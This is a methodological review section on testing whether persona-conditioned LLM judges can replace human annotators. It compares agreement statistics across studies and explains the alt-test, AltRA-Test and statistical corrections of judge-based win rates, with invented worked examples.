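This bias matters most when a study compares personalized responses with generic ones, because usually only one response in each pair mentions the user. It should matter less when both responses are personalized.

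### What could explain the differences

Even a benchmark with invented users and deliberate errors can produce a large gap between people and judges. In *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), users state preferences in conversation and sometimes change them. The task is to decide whether a new response uses that information properly, makes too little use of it, or uses something that doesn't apply. People recognized 94.4% of the responses that made too little use of the information, while the best judge with published results recognized 63.9%.

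The table compares this study with the others.

| Study | Task | What raters knew about the user's wishes | Human labels | Human–judge result | Human–human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Score responses written to follow or avoid a list | The list itself | One annotator per pair | 97.5% | Not measured |
| Ning and colleagues (iPrefBench) | Mark each criterion as pass or fail | Criteria; the judge also had the true profile and intended answers | One annotator per run | 95.7% (κ = 0.89) | Not measured |
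| *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (URS Bench) | Choose the more personalized and useful response | A profile based on real posts | Majority vote | 90.1% (κ = 0.80) | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues (PersEvalBench) | Say whether a response makes proper use of the user's history | A synthetic conversation history | Two annotators | Judge found 63.9% of under-personalized responses, people 94.4% | κ = 0.72 for all responses |
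| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, relevance | Say whether a fact should affect a response | Facts from real conversations | Three annotators, compared individually | κ = 0.30 | κ = 0.43 |
| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, preference | Compare a personalized response with a generic one | Facts from real conversations | Average of three annotators | Correlation 0.11–0.38 | Correlation 0.33 |

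Percentages, κ and correlations are on different scales, so the studies in the table can't be ranked precisely. The studies also differ from each other in several design choices at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of those choices. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

**Explicit criteria** are the best-supported explanation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash chose between two responses, one of which followed the user's list of criteria. It picked that response in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject, when it saw only the question and the responses, and in 98–99% when it also saw the list and the user's profile. The profile probably didn't cause the improvement, since giving judges a profile without the list tended to make them less accurate.

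LLM judges agree less with people on criteria that are hard to check, even when those criteria are written down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which had verifiable requirements, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 88% as high as between two people. It was 58% as high on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations (made-up content). The answers, judges and raters were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the criteria. The study didn't involve personas, but Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in theirs, with much higher agreement on fidelity to a role than on consistency of style.

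The effect of **contrast between the responses** is harder to assess. The two responses in each *Personalized RewardBench* pair were about as different as possible in how well they followed the list, whereas a personalized response and a generic one can be nearly identical. Itzhak and colleagues' consensus filter likewise removed many close calls. Strong contrast surely makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. Without the list, Gemini still chose the wrong response in about a quarter of the *Personalized RewardBench* pairs. None of these studies varied the contrast while keeping the criteria the same, so it's unknown how much of the 97.5% contrast explains.

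**Whether users are real or synthetic** can't alone explain the differences in agreement. The URS Bench validation used profiles based on real social media posts and reported high agreement, while Liu and colleagues used synthetic histories and found that judges missed many errors. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares the two kinds of data, but only for extracting facts. Its relevance and preference results come only from real users, so they can't show whether judges would agree with people more often about synthetic users.

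**Combining human labels** raises agreement, but it can't explain the two highest figures in the table, which come from studies that used one annotator per item. It does affect how to interpret the low figures. For task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a judge's average correlation was 0.418 with a single rater and 0.519 with the average of all three raters. The correlation between two raters was 0.474, so the judge falls below or above human agreement depending on which comparison is used.

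The preference ratings in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* have the same problem. The judges' correlations are with the average of three annotators, while the human figure of 0.325 is between two individuals. If all annotators are equally consistent and r is the correlation between any two, a fourth annotator's expected correlation with the average of the other three is:

r√3 / √(1 + 2r) = 0.325 × 1.73 / √1.65 ≈ 0.44

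The best judge's 0.38 isn't far below the agreement between human annotators, so much of its apparent weakness comes from disagreement among people. That disagreement can't explain the worst judge's 0.11.

**The judge model** affects results within a study. When Liu and colleagues tested judges on their whole benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognized 58.5% of under-personalized responses and Qwen3-32B only 19.2%. But model quality doesn't explain the differences between studies. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old and modest model, achieved the 97.5%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on a harder task. Newer models may do better on that task, but someone would have to repeat the study to find out.

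A single experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could take pairs with large and small differences, show each pair with and without explicit criteria, and use the same judge and annotators throughout. Including both real and synthetic profiles would test a third explanation with little extra effort.

### Agreement among LLM judges is not agreement with people

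Researchers often report that a second LLM judge agrees with the first. In the URS Bench validation, two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.81. Ning and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with their main judge on 95.9% of criteria. These checks help show that a result doesn't depend on one model, but they don't show that people would agree with the judges, because both judges may make the same mistake.

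The next table shows average agreement for each combination of raters.

| Study | What they judged | Two people | Two LLMs | A person and an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* | Relevance of a fact (κ) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Task quality (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Linguistic acceptability (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
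| Mukherjee and colleagues | Hallucinations (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In the last two rows, LLMs agreed with one another about as well as people did, but the final column shows that their shared judgments often differed from people's. Agreement among LLMs is therefore not enough to show that they can replace human raters. In the first row, LLMs agreed with one another even more than people did, largely because they shared a lower threshold for calling a fact relevant.

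Adding LLM judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so the ten provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored these correlations.

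Judges from different companies can still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues likewise found the strongest dependence among the most accurate judges, including ones from different providers. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model.

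Shared errors are a particular concern for persona fit because models may have learned the same stereotypes of users or the same bias toward responses that mention the user. Disagreement among judges is more informative than agreement, because if two judges choose different winners, at least one of them must disagree with any given annotator.

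## Deciding whether the judge can replace annotators

A κ of 0.60 between a persona-conditioned judge and human annotators isn't enough to decide whether to use the judge. Calling it "moderate" or "substantial" agreement doesn't help, because neither word shows whether another annotator would have given better labels. The decision also depends on how the verdicts will be used. If they will train a model, every wrong label can do harm, but if they are only used to compute a win rate, errors in opposite directions cancel out.

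Researchers can test whether the judge's labels are about as good as another annotator's and, if they are, use them in place of human labels. Alternatively, they can use a human-labelled sample to correct the final result for the judge's mistakes. Correction can work with a less accurate judge, but it only improves averages such as win rates and doesn't change individual verdicts.

### The alternative annotator test

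Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the judge with each annotator in turn:

1. At least three annotators and the judge label the same randomly chosen items, ideally 50 to 100 of them.
2. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
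3. Whichever of the two has the higher share is closer to the group on that item. If the shares are equal, the item is a tie.
4. Test whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the person left out. "Nearly" is set by a cost allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and make the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests.
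6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

For step 4, score each item +1 if the annotator is closer to the group, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the average score, s as its standard deviation and n as the number of items, the test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

The judge beats the annotator if t is far enough below zero. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. It makes sense to give up more accuracy when the annotators are more expensive.

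In this invented example, three graduate students label 100 pairs for the Beginner Student, choosing A or B with no ties allowed. All three agree on 72 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 61 of those. On the other 28, the students split two to one, and the judge agrees with the majority on 21.

With only two labels, a student can be closer to the group than the judge only when all three students agree and the judge doesn't, which happens on 11 pairs. The judge is closer when it joins the other two students against the one left out. With ε = 0.15, the results are:

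| Student left out | Judge closer | Student closer | Tie | t | p-value | Corrected threshold | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 14 | 11 | 75 | −3.59 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Student 2 | 5 | 11 | 84 | −2.26 | 0.013 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Student 3 | 2 | 11 | 87 | −1.71 | 0.045 | 0.027 | No |

The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The judge beats two of the three students, so ω is 0.67 and the judge passes.

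The judge passes only because of the allowance, ε. It agrees with a student on 77% of pairs on average, while two students agree on 81%. With ε = 0.10 it would fail, because it would beat only Student 1, and with ε = 0 it would beat nobody. In the data Calderon and colleagues used, almost every judge passed when ε was above 0.3 and almost none when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify ε before they see the judge's labels.

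Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which is also the closest to a persona study, because experts compared two chatbot conversations and chose a winner or a tie. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time but did not beat any expert. The models are now old, and the test was also weaker on this dataset because most conversations had only two expert labels, so leaving out one expert left only one for comparison.

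When labels are very unevenly distributed, a judge that always chooses the usual winner can pass, because it ties with the annotators on most items. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with a rare majority label. A persona study needs this correction whenever one model usually wins for a persona.

### AltRA-Test, for annotators who label different items

The alt-test needs at least 30 items from each annotator. If there are fewer, it has to use a weaker statistical test. Each annotator in the study by Itzhak and colleagues labelled 12 pairs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed *ALTRA-TEST* for studies like this one, where different people label different items.

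AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It works by resampling:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. Draw three human labels for each item. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's α for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Subtract the human α from the mixed α, then add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human α).
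5. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

The margin grows with human disagreement. The mixed panel's α may be at most 0.02 below the human α when the human α is 0.80, and at most 0.06 below it when the human α is 0.40.

These margins allow a larger gap between the judge and people than they appear to. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and one pair is still two people after the judge replaces an annotator. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, its agreement with people can be up to 0.15 × (1 − human α) lower than human–human agreement.

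| Human–human α | Margin for the panel | Lowest human–judge α that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In practice the judge has to do somewhat better than the last column, because the test also allows for sampling error. Still, the bottom row is very lenient.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asked for reasoning before the label, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs (35.3%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47.3%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because a judge with up to five prompts has several chances to pass on the same items. Researchers who try several prompts should use separate items to choose one, then test only that one.

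Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed for the persuasiveness of arguments. One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

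The two tests often disagree. On datasets where both could be run, they gave different decisions in 26 of 94 cases. For irony detection, AltRA-Test accepted nine of eleven judges and the alt-test accepted none. AltRA-Test is the better default because it made better decisions in simulations where the correct labels were known. Researchers should also state in advance which test they will use.

### When people barely agree

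Omar and colleagues recommend AltRA-Test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. If annotators label almost at random, a judge that labels at random will agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. In the paper's simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05.

This rule could exclude many persona studies. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, such as images or voices, human α was below 0.2. The annotators in the study by Itzhak and colleagues had a negative average κ on personalized prompts. If a larger sample confirmed this result, a replacement test would be pointless. The researchers would first need to find out whether the persona has too little detail, the instructions are unclear or the annotators have different tastes.

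### How many items to label

About 100 items are often enough to decide whether a judge can replace annotators. In simulations with four possible labels, AltRA-Test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the human annotators with 100 items, and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse judges in both cases. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items needed 115 on average to pass.

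Persona studies may need more than 100 items. With two labels, the test accepted only 82% of the better judges, even with 200 items, because chance agreement is high and differences are harder to detect. A choice between A, B and tie probably falls between the two cases, so 150 to 200 items would be safer.

Annotators in the study by Itzhak and colleagues took about five minutes per pair. At that rate, collecting three labels for each of 100 items takes 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 annotator-hours per persona.

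| Items per persona | Labels per item | Annotator-hours for one persona | Annotator-hours for four personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 17 | 67 |
| 100 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
| 200 | 3 | 50 | 200 |

Earlier studies paid annotators $12 to $40 an hour, so 25 hours of annotation would cost between $300 and $1,000. With the alt-test, three people would each have to work for more than eight hours. AltRA-Test would allow 25 people to work for an hour each, which is better for long responses that tire readers.

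Testing a judge is worth the effort only if the judge then replaces a lot of human work. Having people label each of the 1,196 candidate items in the study by Itzhak and colleagues once would take about 100 hours, so 50 hours of testing for two personas could be worthwhile. For an evaluation of 200 items, people might as well label everything. The human labels can be reused, though, so testing a newer judge later takes almost no extra work.

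**AltRA-Test needs three human labels per item**, so that one pair of people remains after the judge replaces one annotator. In the study by Itzhak and colleagues, only the two calibration items would qualify. The alt-test can run with two annotators, but Calderon and colleagues consider this less reliable because a single remaining annotator can't show what people agree on. Researchers with two labels per item can still compare human–human with human–judge agreement, or use the labels to correct a win rate. To run AltRA-Test, they would need a third label, which takes about eight more hours for 100 items.

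### Testing each persona separately

A judge can pass on a mixed set of labels and still fail for one persona. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, although it ignored the smaller one.

Omar and colleagues' group-wise variant runs AltRA-Test separately within each group, using only that group's labels. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four judges passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 groups, which they defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues take this as evidence of misalignment with that group, but both judges missed very narrowly, and an occasional near miss is to be expected across 13 tests.

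In a persona study, each persona is a group. If outside readers judge on behalf of personas, their labels for the Beginner Student form one group and their labels for the Advanced Developer form another, even when the same people gave both. If real users state their own preferences, the beginners are one group and the developers are another. Either way, each item needs three labels within the persona, so two for the beginner and one for the developer are not enough.

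The alt-test can also be run once per persona, but the correction should then cover every comparison. Four personas with three annotators each give 12 p-values, which lowers the strictest threshold from 0.009 to 0.0013. The report should list the personas for which the judge passed, because someone building a product for one persona can't tell from "passed for three of four" whether theirs was among them.

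Researchers sometimes want to know how divided users are, for instance whether beginners split evenly over a chatty answer. A judge that always gives the most popular label would pass the ordinary test but hide the split. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a judge if it makes the panel too consistent. This version needs far more data. With 300 items, it accepted only 52% of simulated judges that were exactly as noisy as people.

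### Scoring a judge by how human it looks

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) use a simpler criterion, a z-score:

z = (judge's average κ with people − average κ between people) / standard deviation of the κ values between people

Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1 and its scores correlate with people's at 0.80 or more. Of 54 judges, 23 met this standard. Another four had a z above 1, which they call "super-consistent". The task was to score answers against a reference answer, and people agreed well on the scores (κ = 0.80).

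With three annotators, the standard deviation comes from only three κ values, which makes the criterion erratic. Suppose the three pairs of annotators have κ values of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64. A judge with a κ of 0.60 gets a z of −1.2 and fails. If the values were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.82, a judge with a κ of only 0.47 would get −0.9 and pass. Average human agreement is 0.62 in both cases, so the worse judge passes only because agreement varied more between pairs of annotators. Because the z-score also ignores the number of items, it can describe a judge but is a poor basis for deciding to replace annotators.

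### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 1,000 items for the Beginner Student and prefers X on 60% of them. People and the judge both label a separate random sample of 200 similar items. These numbers are invented, and there are no ties.

| | Judge prefers X | Judge prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer X | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People prefer Y | 30 | 70 | 100 |

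The judge agrees with people on 80% of the sample, with a κ of 0.60. It finds 90% of X's wins (its sensitivity) but only 70% of Y's wins (its specificity), so it favours X. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct the result:

corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. The models are tied by human judgment, and the judge's bias produced X's entire lead.

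A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average error. In the sample, the judge picks X on 60% of items and annotators pick it on 50%, so the judge is 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from the judge's 60% on the main items gives 50% again. This correction also works with ties if each counts as half a win.

| Method | X's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 items | 60% | 57–63% |
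| Corrected by sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 40–60% |
| Corrected by average error | 50% | 43–57% |
| Human labels alone, 200 items | 50% | 43–57% |
| Human labels with a partial adjustment from the judge | 50% | 44–56% |

An interval computed from the judge's scores alone is narrow and misses the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem in real model comparisons. When the judge was substantially biased, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the true win rate, while the intervals from three correction methods contained it about as often as they should.

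But the judge adds little precision here. Correcting by the average error is no more precise than ignoring the judge and using the 200 human labels. The PPI++ method does better by starting from the human labels and using the judge only as far as its accuracy justifies. With it, the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as one from about 290 human labels alone. Even if the judge labelled a million items, that number would rise only to about 320. For estimating a win rate, this judge therefore saves at most about 40% of the human labels, even though a κ of 0.60 can look like a good reason to automate.

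Correction needs only one human label per item, so labeling 200 items takes about 17 hours. The sample has to come from the same persona and the same pair of models as the main evaluation, because the judge's errors may differ for other personas or models. Correction also treats the human labels as correct, so if outside readers provide them, the corrected figure estimates only what such readers prefer.

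### When the human sample doesn't match the users

These corrections assume that the labelled sample is representative, but it often isn't. For example, crowd workers may be younger than a product's users, or annotators may skip the longest responses. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction for this case that also uses ratings from a persona-conditioned judge.

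Their method trains a model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona-conditioned judge's rating. It applies this model to the target population, then corrects the average prediction using the errors on items that people did rate:

estimate = average prediction for the target + weighted average of (human rating − prediction)

The weights are larger for types of rater and content that are underrepresented in the labelled sample relative to the target population, and for types with higher rater dropout.

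Suppose half of a product's users are beginners, but only 20% of the annotators are. The model predicts average ratings out of 100, and the annotators then give their own ratings.

| | Share of annotators | Share of users | Predicted rating | Human rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20% | 50% | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Developers | 80% | 50% | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The average prediction for the users is 65. The annotators' average error is −0.4 because most of them are developers, and correcting by that would give 64.6. Weighting the two groups equally changes the average error to −4 and the estimate to 61, which is correct for these users.

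The estimator is called doubly robust because it gives valid results if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. More exactly, the product of their errors has to shrink faster than 1/√N as N, the number of unlabelled target items, grows. Both can therefore be somewhat wrong, as long as they improve quickly enough with more data. A poor persona-conditioned judge makes the predictions worse but doesn't necessarily invalidate the estimate.

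The most demanding assumption is that annotators and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. If beginners paid to annotate are more patient than beginners who use the product, and nobody recorded patience, the weights can't correct for the difference. They also can't make up for a missing group, so a sample without beginners can't support reliable conclusions about them.

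Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets while varying how unrepresentative the human sample was and how good the persona ratings were. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average rating. RePPI and PPI++ also combine human and judge ratings, but they assume a representative sample.

| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |
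| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The doubly robust method was clearly the best, although its 86% was well short of the 95% it was supposed to reach. The bottom row is the most relevant to anyone considering using only the average of a persona-conditioned judge's ratings.

The evidence comes more from simulations than from real evaluations. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5. Those for DICES came from people, but in the main tests the persona ratings were copies of the human ratings with errors added. In a further test with real LLM judges on DICES, GPT-5's persona ratings correlated at only 0.43 with people's, but the method still did much better than RePPI. None of these tests involved choosing between two responses for a written persona, so the method's value for that task is plausible but untested.

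### Ranking models with an imperfect judge

Researchers who only want to know which model suits a persona best may not need accurate verdicts on single items. In Han and Kim's study, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked chatbots in almost the same order as Arena's voters did, despite a κ of 0.27. Whether this works depends on how the judge's errors are spread across the models.

Suppose each model is compared with the same baseline, and the judge is right 65% of the time, whichever response people prefer. Its win rates are then:

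judge's win rate = 0.35 + 0.30 × true win rate

Models with true win rates of 70%, 60% and 50% get win rates of 56%, 53% and 50% from the judge, so the order is right but the gaps are smaller. Reliably distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 4,300 items per model, which is affordable with an LLM judge.

The ranking can be wrong if the judge favors one model's style. In the next example, both judges agree with people on 65% of items for each model. But the biased judge agrees with people on 85% of the items model Q wins and only 45% of the items it loses, perhaps because Q writes long, friendly answers.

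| | True win rate | Judge with even errors | Judge that favours Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| Model Q | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The biased judge ranks Q first, and adding more items would only make the wrong order look more certain. Average agreement on single items can't distinguish between these two judges. Researchers have to compare each model's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human annotators, separately for each persona, because a judge may overrate friendly answers for beginners but not for developers.

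Ranking only a few models is a weak test of a judge. With three models, a judge that orders them at random gets the right order one time in six. The human study by Itzhak and colleagues covered only two model pairs, so it can't show whether the judge would rank a longer list correctly. Closely matched models also take many labels to separate. With human labels alone, distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes about 380 labels per model, or 32 annotator-hours at five minutes per label.

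A judge that ranked last year's models correctly may overrate a new one whose style it favours. Human annotators therefore need to label some of each new model's responses before anyone relies on the judge's ranking of it.
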